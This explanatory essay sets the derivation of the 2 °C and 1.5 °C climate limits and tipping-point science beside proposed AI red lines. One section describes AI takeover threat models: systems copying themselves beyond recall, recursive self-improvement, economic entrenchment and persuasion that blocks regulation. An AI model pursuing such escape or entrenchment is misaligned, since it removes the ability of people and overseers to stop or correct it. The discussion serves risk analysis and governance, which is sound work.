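# Climate temperature limits and AI red lines: setting a threshold before the point of no return

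## Commitment, realisation and points of no return

The 2 °C and 1.5 °C limits are ceilings on global warming above the 1850–1900 average temperature. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. One argument for a ceiling is that some changes in the Earth system continue after the warming that started them has stopped. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed similar limits called red lines, which are prohibitions, agreed in advance, on an AI use, behaviour, capability or development practice. One proposal would ban self-replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself and, in the strong sense of the term, also keeps them running without human help. Another would ban autonomous weapon systems, which select targets and apply force without human intervention.

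Both kinds of limit assume that it can become too late to prevent damage well before the damage occurs. Most of the vocabulary for describing this comes from climate scientists, who have had longer to work out what it means.

### The Greenland ice sheet

A tipping element is a large part of the Earth system, such as an ice sheet, that can shift to a different state once warming passes a critical level, called its tipping threshold. Researchers can only estimate this threshold, so they always give it as a range. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (Kopp, Shwom and colleagues, 2016) traces the metaphor to the literal tipping of objects such as coal wagons in a Yorkshire foundry. A wagon reaches its tipping point when its own motion commits it to falling over, and the coal lands a moment later. For an ice sheet, the delay between commitment and the resulting change can last thousands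 of years.

Greenland's ice holds enough water to raise the world's seas by about 7.4 m. The sheet is thick, so its surface lies high up, in cold air. When it melts, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, which lowers it further. Past a certain level of warming this feedback needs no more help from outside. In one model that Kopp and colleagues describe, an ice sheet under 1 °C of warming can settle at any of three sizes: 100%, 60% or 20% of today's volume. Under 1.6 °C only one stable size remains, about 15%. A world that reaches 1.6 °C and stays there has, in that model, signed up for about 6 m of sea-level rise from Greenland, even if the temperature never rises again. (Other estimates of the threshold differ by some tenths of a degree.)

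Commitment is the moment after which an outcome will follow even if its cause stops growing. Realisation is the later period in which the outcome happens. The two can be far apart in time because ice can leave an ice sheet only so fast through its margins. *West Antarctic Meltwater can Prevent an AMOC Collapse* (2025) collects published durations for a full collapse, which range from 1,000 to 15,000 years. The speed depends on how far warming goes beyond the threshold. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, give about 10,000 years at 1.5 °C and possibly less than 1,000 above 2 °C. Nils Bochow, who has simulated the melting, gives a longer estimate in Science Norway's *How much heat can the Greenland ice sheet really handle?*, of thousands to tens of thousands of years at a steady 3 to 4 °C. These estimates differ widely, but even the shortest is measured in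 centuries, while the warming that starts the process takes decades.

Sea level as a whole has the same lag. For a path that reaches about 2.8 °C of warming in 2100, Kopp and colleagues cite a projected rise of about 0.6 m by that year, less than a tenth of the committed rise of about 6.4 m.

Commitment can also be partial, and it can arise without a threshold when a system adjusts slowly to a change that has already happened. Box, Hubbard and colleagues (2022), in *Greenland ice sheet climate disequilibrium and committed sea-level rise*, calculated how much ice Greenland must lose to come into balance with the climate of 2000–2019. They found at least 274 ± 68 mm of sea-level rise, from the loss of 3.3% of the ice volume, whatever path the climate takes this century. The Geological Survey of Denmark and Greenland, where Box works, says in *Glaciologists cut through melt uncertainty of Greenland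 Ice Sheet* that this loss could occur within the century.

### Stopping the cause and reversing it

The definition of commitment assumes that the cause stops growing, and doesn't cover what happens if people reduce it. Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023), in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, tested this with two independent ice-sheet models. They simulated warming until 2100, then cooling over 100 to 10,000 years, and ran the models for another 100,000 years. If warming fell back to 1.5 °C by 2200, the sheet survived in both models, even after a global peak of 6 °C or more, and its long-term contribution to sea level stayed below 1 m. When the cooling took more than 5,000 years, all the ice could disappear before any of it grew back. In one model, the sheet also failed to regrow at temperatures up to half a degree below the threshold that had destroyed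 it, an effect scientists call hysteresis.

Passing a limit for a time and then returning below it is an overshoot. For simple systems there is a rule that separates safe overshoots from unsafe ones, and Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, state it as

σMD² < 16,

where M is how far the system goes past its threshold, D is how long it stays there, and σ is a constant that differs from system to system. Duration counts twice over. If the excess is four times as large, the system can bear it for only half as long. The rule holds when the overshoot is small and the driving force changes slowly, and it describes a single system with an outside driver. Sinet and colleagues extend it to pairs in which a slow element, such as the Greenland ice sheet, pushes a faster one, such as the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC),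 the system of currents that carries warm water north. These are conceptual models, so the rule gives the shape of the trade-off and no date for the real ice sheet.

A newer simulation looks less encouraging for the Greenland ice sheet. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, ran a full climate model with a responsive ice sheet through warming, then zero emissions, then cooling. The AMOC weakened as temperatures rose and recovered promptly as they fell, with no sign of a tipping threshold in that model. The ice sheet kept shrinking after emissions stopped. Cooling only slowed the loss, and the sheet was still much smaller when the temperature returned to its pre-industrial level. This does not really contradict Bochow and colleagues, whose runs cover a hundred thousand years, because ice sheets take tens of thousands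 of years to regrow and Guo's runs cover only centuries.

Whether the loss of Greenland's ice counts as irreversible therefore depends on the time horizon. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, a review of how researchers use the word, reports that two influential studies separate a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The loss of Greenland's ice would be irreversible on both horizons.

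### Four moments

In a change of this kind it helps to keep four moments apart:

- **The line is reached.** Warming arrives at the limit that governments chose.
- **The outcome is committed.** Halting the warming would no longer save the ice.
- **People notice.** Scientists establish that the ice sheet has begun an irreversible retreat.
- **The harm is realised.** The sea rises over the land.

Only commitment and realisation have a fixed order, with commitment first. Governments can set the line too high, so that warming reaches it after commitment. People can notice commitment early, if their models are good, or very late. In *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, Stokes, Bamber and colleagues (2025) write that past warming may already have committed the ice sheets to instability, and that we might not find out until the retreat is well underway. They also point to a delay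 in confirming that the line has been crossed. By the usual convention, the world has passed 1.5 °C only when a 20-year average exceeds it, and the official date is the middle of those 20 years, so confirmation comes about a decade late. A single year above 1.5 °C, such as 2024, does not count.

A limit on warming works by preventing further warming, so it is useful only if it is set below the level that commits the climate to the change it is meant to prevent. Above that level, stopping further warming is not enough. People have to reverse the warming quickly, and even that may not work. If Stokes and colleagues are right about 1.5 °C, that limit is too high to protect the ice sheets, though it may still protect other parts of the climate.

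The timing of the harm is almost no help in finding the moment of commitment, because the delay between them differs from one tipping element to another. Kopp and colleagues cite a study in which Arctic sea ice followed temperature with no lag, while Greenland lags by millennia. Greenland's delay also depends on how much warming follows the commitment, so nobody can date the commitment by subtracting a standard figure from the date of the first serious flooding.

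Some systems fluctuate more widely and more slowly as they approach a threshold, which can in principle serve as a warning. According to Kopp and colleagues, this works only if the shift itself is slow compared with the system's ordinary fluctuations, so that the signs have time to build up, and the fluctuations are quick enough to measure. An ice sheet meets the first condition but may well fail the second.

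One objection to emphasising commitment is that coastal societies might adapt at little cost if the sea takes several thousand years to rise, as Kopp and colleagues say. Stokes and colleagues reply that rates above 10 mm a year, more than twice the recent rate, would strain adaptation, and they think such rates are possible by 2100. Even when a committed outcome arrives slowly enough to be easier to live with, it still can't be avoided.

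Lenton and colleagues define the urgency of a situation as τ/T, where τ is the time people need to react to an alert and T is the time left to prevent the bad outcome. When τ/T rises above 1, the response takes longer than the time left, and they say we have lost control. This can happen before the threshold is crossed. For the climate, they put τ, the time needed to bring net emissions to zero, at 30 years at best, and suggest that T may already have shrunk towards zero. People could still have some control over how fast the damage happens.

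### The AI point of no return

The same reasoning appears in writing about AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo states it clearly in *The date of AI Takeover*. He thinks the date that matters for people planning their careers around AI risk is "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". This could fall years before the date they tend to ask about, when AI systems might take control of the world. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, whose examples of the same point include climate change, where the effects are so delayed that we could be past the point of no return long before we feel them.

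Kokotajlo gives three imagined examples. In one, a highly capable system is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. In another, many weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, and public debate has become so poisoned that no government will take the risk seriously.

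None of these cases is technically irreversible, because someone could still switch the machines off. A purely technical definition would put the point of no return at the moment when no human action, however united, could undo the situation. Kokotajlo's date comes earlier because he counts the limits of politics and persuasion as real limits. He also ties it to a particular group, those who want to reduce the risk, but a broader definition is more useful for international rules. Under that definition, the AI point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer prevent a catastrophic AI outcome, whether or not harm is yet visible. This is stricter than commitment in the climate sense, which leaves cooling as a possible way out, because after the AI point of no return it is too late to stop or reverse course.

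In the LessWrong discussion *ai timelines and points of no return*, a participant considers the idea of a "soft" point of no return, at which the systems could in theory be turned off but the geopolitical will to do so has gone. The participant objects that political will comes and goes, and asks in what sense its loss could be irreversible. I think the objection succeeds against any definition that looks only at will on a given day. It is weaker against a definition that includes a time limit, since will that returns after the window for action has closed changes nothing. But the objection does mean that dating an AI point of no return involves forecasting politics as well as technology. Kokotajlo allows that influence might fade over several years, and that the fading may have begun already.

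Writers have proposed several ways AI might reach a point of no return. Copies of a system could be running on so many machines outside its developer's control that nobody could recall them all. AI systems could build more capable AI systems, which would build better ones in turn (recursive self-improvement), too quickly for anyone to intervene. Governments and companies could also depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would itself be a disaster.

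### Lines, margins and time

A guardrail is a limit set in advance on a measurable quantity to keep a system away from an intolerable outcome. The temperature limits are guardrails. The safety margin is the distance between such a limit and the estimated threshold it protects against, measured in degrees for the climate. People who have to act also need to know the lead time, which is the time between reaching the limit and reaching the point of no return.

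Converting a margin into a lead time requires a rate of change. Guo and colleagues warm their simulated planet by 0.2 °C per decade. At that rate, a margin of half a degree lasts 25 years, less than the 30 years that Lenton and colleagues allow for reaching net zero. The comparison is rough, since warming slows as emissions fall, but it shows how a margin that looks comfortable in degrees can be too small in years. For AI, the corresponding rate is often given as a doubling time, the time a measured capability takes to double.

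Some AI red lines have no measurable quantity behind them. A ban on a kind of weapon, for example, forbids a type of conduct, so it makes little sense to ask how many units remain before the threshold. An if-then commitment is closer to a guardrail. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes it, a developer names a capability in advance, such as the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, along with the protections a model with that capability will need. The developer agrees to delay deployment or development if those protections are not ready. Work can go on once the protections exist, whereas a red line forbids the thing outright. Both red lines and if-then commitments can fail as a temperature limit can, if the test showing that the line has been reached comes back too late to act.

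The margin people need between a temperature limit and the point of commitment depends on how fast the temperature rises, how long they take to notice and respond, and how wrong their estimate of the threshold might be. An AI red line has to allow for the same kinds of factors, but people have much less evidence about where its threshold lies.

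## How the 2°C limit was derived

The 2 °C limit is older than the term "tipping element", which climate scientists took up in the 2000s. The people who first arrived at the number wanted to keep the Earth from getting much warmer than it had been over the last few hundred thousand years. They were not trying to find the temperature at which an ice sheet becomes unstable.

### Proposals before 1995

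The idea of judging climate policy by a temperature came from William Nordhaus, a Yale economist. He spent a year in the 1970s at IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, where he shared an office with a climatologist. Nordhaus told IIASA (2019) that when the climatologist asked whether he knew about climate change, he answered "a little bit, not much". He taught himself the subject, added the carbon cycle to an energy model he had already built, and wrote *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975) and then *Strategies for the Control of Carbon Dioxide* (1977).

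Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) reproduces a passage from Nordhaus's work in the 1970s. Nordhaus wrote that distinct past climates differed by about 5 °C and that the present climate is near the warm end of that range. Warming of 2 or 3 °C above the current average would therefore take the world "outside of the range of observations" for the last several hundred thousand years. The passage gives a reason for caution but doesn't explain what would go wrong. It also measures warming from the 1970s rather than from pre-industrial times, and it leaves open whether the figure is 2 or 3 °C. Carlo and Julia Jaeger, who researched the history at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, still think it may be the first suggestion of 2 °C as a critical limit for policy.

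In 1990 a team at the Stockholm Environment Institute considered limits on several quantities, including sea-level rise and the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air. They suggested a temperature limit of 2 °C but warned that warming beyond 1 °C "may elicit rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" and cause extensive damage to ecosystems. This proposal came closer than the other early ones to describing what scientists now call tipping risk.

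In 1992 governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Article 2 commits them to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they did not specify that level.

### A window of tolerable temperatures

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a panel of scientists that advises the German government, proposed an answer in March 1995, just before the convention's first conference in Berlin. WBGU's *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995) starts from two principles, "preserving Creation" and avoiding unreasonable costs.

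The council turned the first principle into a range of temperatures. Human beings and today's ecosystems developed within the temperature range of recent geological time, so the council considered it intolerable for people to push the global average outside it. That range ran from 10.4 °C in the last ice age to 16.1 °C in the Eemian, the warm period before that ice age. The council then widened it by half a degree at each end, to between 9.9 and 16.6 °C. The global average in 1995 was 15.3 °C, which was 1.3 °C below the upper limit.

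All these figures are absolute temperatures, and the statement never gives its ceiling as 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. The missing figure is in a fuller account of the method from 1999. Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues, in *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, repeat every temperature in the council's window and add a pre-industrial average of 14.6 °C. (Hans-Joachim Schellnhuber was the council's deputy chair in 1995.) With that baseline the ceiling comes to exactly 2 °C:

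| | Global average | Relative to pre-industrial |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the window | 9.9 °C | −4.7 °C |
| Last ice age, coldest | 10.4 °C | −4.2 °C |
| Pre-industrial | 14.6 °C | 0 |
| 1995 | 15.3 °C | +0.7 °C |
| Eemian, warmest | 16.1 °C | +1.5 °C |
| Top of the window | 16.6 °C | +2.0 °C |

Petschel-Held and colleagues took the two historical extremes from a 1987 work by the climatologist Schönwiese. They explain that the council used global temperature as a "rough, but robust" stand-in because there was no model that could translate any change in climate into ecological damage, and no measure of how much damage is too much.

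### Limits on cost and speed

The council used the second principle to set a limit on how fast the world may warm. The economists it relied on thought climate costs of 3–5% of gross world product, sustained for decades, would seriously disrupt societies. The council took the top of that range, 5%, as the most the world could bear. For scale, it noted that West Germany was then transferring about 5% of the national product to the East every year.

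To convert the 5% figure into a rate of warming, the council began with published estimates that a doubling of CO2 would cost 1–2% of world product a year. In its models, that doubling corresponded to warming of about 0.2 °C per decade. The estimates left out droughts, floods, storms and the interaction of climate change with other pressures such as soil degradation. Allowing for these omissions, the council judged that warming at 0.2 °C per decade could cost as much as 5%. It described assumptions of this kind as an "educated guess". The statement's main text dates the doubling of CO2 to the end of the twenty-first century and its appendix to the middle, yet both link it to roughly the same rate of warming.

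The permitted speed also falls as the ceiling gets nearer, because the council assumed that societies and ecosystems find it harder to adapt near the edge of the window. In the last degree, where *T* is the global average temperature, the limit becomes

maximum warming per decade = 0.2 °C × √(16.6 − *T*).

The rule allows the world to warm by up to 0.2 °C per decade at 15.6 °C, by up to 0.1 °C per decade at 16.35 °C, and not at all at 16.6 °C. Under this rule, warming would slow well before it reached the limit. Governments later adopted the ceiling but not the rule about speed. In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016), Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues remark that limits on longer-term warming trends have received little attention, "maybe unjustifiably so".

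### Working backwards to emissions

Climate researchers usually start from an assumed path of emissions, calculate the resulting climate, and leave others to decide whether it is acceptable. Every path they choose may lead to an unacceptable climate. Cost–benefit analysis finds the best path directly, but only after everyone has agreed on a single measure of welfare that puts a value on human lives, other species and the interests of future generations. Petschel-Held and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect such an agreement before climate negotiations begin.

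The council worked backwards from the damage it considered intolerable. It derived the window of climates that avoid that damage, then used a simplified model of the carbon cycle and the climate, supplied by Klaus Hasselmann's group at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, to find the emission paths that stay inside the window. Politicians could then choose among these paths on other grounds, such as fairness or feasibility. The English summary, WBGU's *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995), calls the exercise a "Gedankenexperiment" (thought experiment).

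The main result was that emissions have to fall almost to zero over several centuries. The council estimated that people could still emit just under 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon, and said this could rise to about 2,000 billion under other plausible model settings. The 1999 calculation gives a similar figure. In that model, a world that settles at 2 °C can absorb 1,975 billion tonnes in all, and people had emitted 426 billion by 1995, which leaves about 1,550 billion.

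Very different paths can stay under the same total. The council compared two:

- **Delay.** Emissions keep growing at the current pace for somewhat less than 30 years, then fall by about 40% within a few years. Over 200 years this path allows 820 billion tonnes.
- **Early, steady cuts.** After a transition of about five years, emissions fall by just under 1% a year until 2155, and more slowly after that. This path allows 802 billion tonnes.

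The difference is 18 billion tonnes, or a little over two years of emissions at the 1995 rate. To gain that, the world would have had to make cuts that the council thought the economy could not absorb, so it recommended the steady path.

When Petschel-Held and colleagues used the model to find the largest emissions the window allowed, the best solution began with a burst of about 125 billion tonnes in a single year, about sixteen times the actual figure. The rules allowed this because they limited only temperature and its rate of change. The researchers therefore added a rule that emissions could change by no more than 2% a year. Under this limit, the world could continue with business as usual for at most 15 years, and after that it had to cut emissions by the full 2% every year for a long time.

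They also tried limiting warming to 0.1 °C per decade instead of 0.2 °C and found that no permitted path was left. The council had written that ecosystems would probably struggle to adapt to anything faster than 0.1 °C per decade. It reached 0.2 °C by assuming that nature was twice as resilient as experts usually thought, and a permitted path existed only because of that assumption.

### The half degree

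The council was also lenient about temperature. It set the ceiling half a degree above 16.1 °C, the warmest temperature of the Eemian. If that temperature had been a threshold to protect against, a cautious council would have set the ceiling below it to leave a safety margin.

The German text can mislead here, because it says the council widened the window *vorsichtshalber*, "as a precaution". The precaution was against asking too much. The council explains that it drew all its boundaries widely so as not to overstate what climate policy would have to do, and it describes the resulting cuts as a minimum. This is a sound way to argue for a minimum. If even a generous window requires emissions to fall almost to zero, then a stricter window requires at least as much. But a number chosen because it was generous makes a poor ceiling, and that is how governments came to use it. Without the extra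 half degree the top of the window would have been 1.5 °C above pre-industrial, with 0.8 °C left in 1995. (The match with the later 1.5 °C limit is a coincidence, since that limit has a separate history.)

Tipping elements play no part in the derivation. The council expected drastic changes in ecosystems outside the window, but it did not estimate a threshold for any ice sheet, ocean current or forest. Its statement touches on tipping only in a passing mention of "irreversibilities" among the further factors to consider, a note that the cost estimates leave out fluctuations in ocean currents, and a diagram on the back cover that includes thawing permafrost. By 1999, Petschel-Held and colleagues had named a breakdown of the Atlantic circulation as the kind of limit the method could use, but they wrote that the boundaries for a runaway greenhouse effect or the melting of West Antarctica "cannot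 yet be established reliably".

The 2 °C ceiling could still have ended up below the tipping thresholds by luck, but it may not have for Greenland. In the ice-sheet model that Kopp and colleagues describe, the sheet's larger stable sizes disappear by 1.6 °C, which is within the council's window.

### From a German proposal to a UN goal

On 25 June 1996, European environment ministers, including Germany's Angela Merkel, declared that global average temperatures should not exceed 2 degrees above the pre-industrial level. They were the first political body to back the limit formally. Accounts differ on where the ministers got the number. Roger Pielke, in *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*, traces the Paris goal directly to the 1995 statement. Carbon Brief traces the ministers' number to Nordhaus and the Stockholm team, without mentioning the council. Both may be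 right, since Nordhaus and the council used much the same argument.

International agreement took another 14 years, and Geden (2013), in *Modifying the 2°C Target*, credits it mainly to persistent European diplomacy. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialised countries, does not mention 2 °C. European heads of government endorsed the limit in 2005 and in 2007 began winning over the United States, China and India. At the 2008 summit of the G8, a group of major economies, American diplomats reportedly removed the references to 2 °C from a draft that Merkel, by then chancellor, had proposed.

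The 2009 Copenhagen conference was supposed to produce a binding treaty but failed. It ended with the Copenhagen Accord, which recognised the case for limiting the rise in temperature but contained no commitments that would achieve it. A year later, in Cancún, the parties to the UNFCCC formally adopted the limit for the first time, recognising that deep cuts in emissions were needed to keep warming since pre-industrial times under 2 °C. They also scheduled a review for 2013–2015 to consider tightening the limit to 1.5 °C.

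The Cancún text says that deep cuts are required "according to science", but Petschel-Held and colleagues had called their numerical results provisional. They said the window rested on value judgements, which politicians had to make together with scientists.

### Is the number arbitrary?

Knutti and colleagues dispute the belief that scientists identified 2 °C as a safe limit. They write that no scientific assessment has ever defended or recommended the target. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, could not have done so, because its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy. Knutti and colleagues see 2 °C as a compromise between what politicians thought possible and what they thought desirable. The evidence on damage doesn't establish 2 °C as a safe limit either. Very hot days, for example, already become about six times as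 frequent at 1 °C of warming, and more than twenty times as frequent at 2 °C.

The lack of a sudden jump also matters for the theory behind the limit. Petschel-Held and colleagues concede that weighing costs against benefits can justify a hard limit only if damage rises extremely fast just beyond it. Otherwise, slightly more warming does only slightly more harm. They defend the method on the grounds that, in practice, governments agree on acceptable limits after a rough scientific assessment, without calculating an optimum, as they did for the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

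Pielke criticizes the data behind the council's upper bound, which depends on an estimate from 1987. He replaces it with the IPCC's 2021 estimate that the last interglacial (the Eemian) was 0.5–1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. He starts from the pre-industrial temperature of 14.6 °C and adds 0.5 °C, the low end of that range, and then the council's 0.5 °C margin, which gives a ceiling of 15.6 °C. By this calculation the 2 °C target should be a 1 °C target, which the world has already passed.

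His calculation uses the bottom of the IPCC's range. The top of the range gives 16.6 °C, the same ceiling the council set, and the middle gives 1.5 °C above pre-industrial. With up-to-date figures, the method therefore gives a limit between 1 and 2 °C, and the council's 2 °C is at the warm end. This makes the limit a little less arbitrary, because the method could not have produced 3 °C. But the newer figures don't justify the extra half degree, which was not derived from data, so new data cannot update it.

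In *Ditch the 2 °C warming goal*, a 2014 comment in *Nature*, David Victor and Charles Kennel argued that the goal was effectively out of reach and that average surface temperature is a bad indicator of the planet's health. Surface warming had slowed since the late 1990s while the oceans kept absorbing heat. They wanted governments to track a set of "vital signs" instead, including ocean heat content and CO2 concentration.

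Knutti and colleagues criticize the 2 °C level but defend temperature as the measure. A good target should track the damage people care about, have a long record of observations, respond to human action in ways scientists understand, and be easy to explain. They think surface temperature best meets these criteria. More than 90% of the extra heat goes into the oceans, but the ocean record is short, with large uncertainties before the 2000s, and deep-sea warming is a poor guide to conditions on land. Greenhouse gas concentrations are easy to measure, but temperatures and impacts would continue to change for decades after concentrations stopped rising. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge that a temperature target ignores ocean acidification, that "pre-industrial" can mean 1750 or 1850–1900, and that a world 2 °C warmer on average would have places up to 5 °C warmer. The slowdown in surface warming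 that Victor and Kennel cited has since ended, which greatly weakens their example.

Carlo and Julia Jaeger accept most of the case against 2 °C as a scientific threshold, but in *Three Views of Two Degrees* (2010) they defend it as a focal point. The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who have to coordinate without talking often succeed by choosing whatever stands out. When he asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Noon has no advantage over other times except that each person expects the other to think of it. In the same way, a round number with some history behind it can help governments agree when no calculation would. The climate scientist Richard Betts, quoted by Carbon Brief, compares the target to a speed limit. The danger at a given speed varies with the road and the driver,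 but a separate limit for each case would be unworkable.

This is a good answer to the complaint that another number would have worked as well. It also fits what happened next. Geden wrote in 2013 that 2 °C was "patently unrealistic" and would have to be modified, but two years later governments kept it in the Paris Agreement and added a stricter aim.

A focal point helps most when people want the same thing and only need to agree on which version of it. Governments agree that warming should stop somewhere, but each would like the others to pay for stopping it, and a common number does not settle who cuts emissions. Geden found that the target had contributed little to ambitious policy and served mainly as a symbol. Knutti and colleagues likewise call it useful for anchoring discussions but ineffective at bringing about emissions cuts. The focal-point argument also can't show that 2 °C is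 safe, since it would support 1 °C or 3 °C equally well if enough governments expected each other to choose it.

A focal point is also hard to move. Pielke borrows the term "anchoring device" from van der Sluijs and colleagues, who argued in 1998 that a policy number sometimes has to be detached from the science behind it, because a number that shifted with every new finding would be a weak basis for policy. This stability suits a treaty but is a risk in a guardrail, because researchers revise their estimates of the danger it protects against. The estimate behind the council's window has fallen by up to a degree since 1995, but the 2 °C ceiling is still in the Paris Agreement.

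## How tipping risk entered the case for 2°C and 1.5°C

The German council did not estimate any tipping thresholds when it derived its 2 °C ceiling in 1995, and it had little reason, given the science of the time, to think any were close. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues recall in their 2019 comment that when the IPCC first discussed "large-scale discontinuities", about two decades earlier, it thought them likely only if warming exceeded 5 °C, three degrees above the council's limit. Estimates of the thresholds have since fallen a long way. Defenders of the temperature limits now cite tipping as a main reason for having them, but each fall in the estimates also means that the limits protect less.

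### The 2008 list

In 2008 Timothy Lenton, Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, Stefan Rahmstorf and four colleagues published *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*, the first major assessment of the subject. A tipping element had to be a part of the Earth system at least about 1,000 km across that human actions this century could push past a threshold. It also had to matter to the working of the whole system or to the welfare of large numbers of people, or be unique and valuable in itself.

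The list had nine candidates: Arctic summer sea ice, the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the AMOC, the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (a recurring swing in tropical Pacific temperatures), the Indian summer monsoon, the West African monsoon together with the Sahara and Sahel, the Amazon rainforest, and the boreal forest of the far north.

The thresholds on that list made 2 °C look fairly cautious. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) gives the 2008 estimates for both West Antarctica and the AMOC as 3.5–5.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, at least 1.5 °C above the limit. Greenland was the exception, because Lenton and colleagues put its threshold at 1–2 °C above the 1980–1999 average, or very roughly 1.5–2.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, a range that includes the limit.

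The list did not lead governments to adopt 2 °C, which European ministers had backed since 1996. The Cancún decision refers to the science in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007.

### From guardrail to defence line

The demand for a limit below 2 °C came mostly from countries that expected to lose land and livelihoods. At Copenhagen in 2009 many Caribbean states rejected 2 °C and warned that even 1.5 °C would undermine the survival of their communities. In Cancún a year later the Alliance of Small Island States and several of the least developed countries asked for a limit below 1.5 °C. More than 100 countries, over two-thirds of the parties to the UNFCCC, came to support them. Support for the 2 °C limit came mainly from rich countries and large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil.

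In 2012 governments set up the Structured Expert Dialogue to inform their planned review of the limit. In a series of meetings between June 2013 and February 2015, delegates put about 260 questions to scientists. More than 70 experts took part, many of them from the IPCC. Andreas Fischlin of Switzerland and Zou Ji of China ran the meetings and summarised them in UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015).

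At the first meeting, Chris Field of the IPCC explained that scientists could not define "dangerous" climate change by themselves, because people have to decide which impacts they want to avoid, in what kind of future world, with what probability and for whom. Jason Lowe of the Hadley Centre, the British climate research institute, suggested several temperature targets, each with its own probability, but governments kept to single numbers.

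By then the world had warmed by 0.85 °C, and scientists could already see damage to crops, fisheries, glaciers and coral reefs. The two facilitators concluded that the "guardrail" concept "no longer works". A guardrail in their stronger sense would fully protect everyone who stays behind it, but people were already suffering harm well below 2 °C. They proposed treating 2 °C as an upper limit, "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended", and added that less warming would be preferable.

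The facilitators also suggested the term "buffer zone" and recommended keeping warming "well below 2 °C". A limit set far below the tipping thresholds already includes a safety margin, so warming can safely approach it. But if some thresholds may lie at or below the limit, warming has to stop short of it to leave any margin. The facilitators did not propose a size for the buffer, so governments could agree to it without agreeing how much warming it ruled out.

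Tipping risk played a small part in this change of language. The IPCC sorts climate risks into five "reasons for concern", one of which, "large-scale singular events", covers the disintegration of ice sheets. At 2 °C, the experts rated the risk from extreme weather and the risk to unique and threatened ecosystems and cultures as high, but the risk of large-scale singular events as only moderate. They placed the Greenland ice sheet's threshold above 1 °C, with low confidence, and below 4 °C, with medium confidence. When delegates asked which tipping points they should know about in judging the 2 °C limit, one expert replied that findings on irreversible ice loss and ocean acidification had improved, and another said there had been some progress in identifying critical thresholds.

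The case for 1.5 °C in the same report is also mainly about gradual harm. The report lists these benefits: most species could keep pace with the changing climate, up to half of coral reefs might remain, sea-level rise might stay below 1 m, some Arctic sea ice might survive, ocean acidification would have only moderate effects, and farmers would have more room to adapt. IPCC experts tried to quantify the difference between the two limits. They counted each step up the risk scale, such as from "very low" to "low", as one unit and found that the extra half degree added an average of half a unit to each key risk.

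Tipping risk entered the case as a possibility the experts could not rule out. The facilitators wrote that it was unclear whether risk rises gradually between 1.5 °C and 2 °C or whether there are also "non-linear effects", for which they saw some evidence in records of past climates. They acknowledged that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust than the science on 2 °C, and advised governments, as a precaution, to push the limit as low as possible.

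Some governments resisted. *2013-2015 review*, Chiew's report from the June 2015 talks in Bonn, describes warnings against picking and choosing among the dialogue's findings. According to the news service of the Third World Network, a development organisation, China and Saudi Arabia questioned whether the resulting decision should have any substantive content (TWN, 2015).

### Paris and its defenders

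Six months later, governments included the facilitators' phrase "well below 2 °C" in Article 2 of the Paris Agreement, along with the stricter aim of 1.5 °C. The only reason the article gives for the temperature goal is that it would "significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change". It doesn't mention tipping points, ice sheets or irreversible change.

In *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016) used tipping risk to give the fullest defence of the Paris limits, arguing that the goal was necessary, feasible and simple. Schellnhuber had been deputy chair of the German council, and the paper updated the council's argument from past climates with a chart. The chart plots global temperature since the last ice age beside bars showing the temperature ranges in which various tipping elements might tip.

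They divided the chart into bands of warming. Between 1 and 3 °C, which includes the Paris range, some important tipping elements might already tip, and part of West Antarctica probably already had. Between 3 and 5 °C, most elements would suffer serious harm. Above 5 °C, they wrote, the world as we know it would be bound to disappear. Ricarda Winkelmann said in the article's press release, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Controlled implosion of fossil industries and explosive renewables development can deliver on Paris* (2016), that "for the Earth system, half a degree really matters". Sea-level rise could peak at about 1.5 m by 2300 with 1.5 °C of warming, but it could reach 2–3 m by then with 2 °C, and Greenland might pass its threshold.

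The chart is strong evidence against 3 °C but weaker evidence for 2 °C, because several of its bars begin below 2 °C. Schellnhuber and colleagues accept this and write that a 2 °C strategy "is not a safe bet". They still call the Paris target the right one, but that conclusion also depends on feasibility and simplicity, because tipping risk alone would have supported a lower limit.

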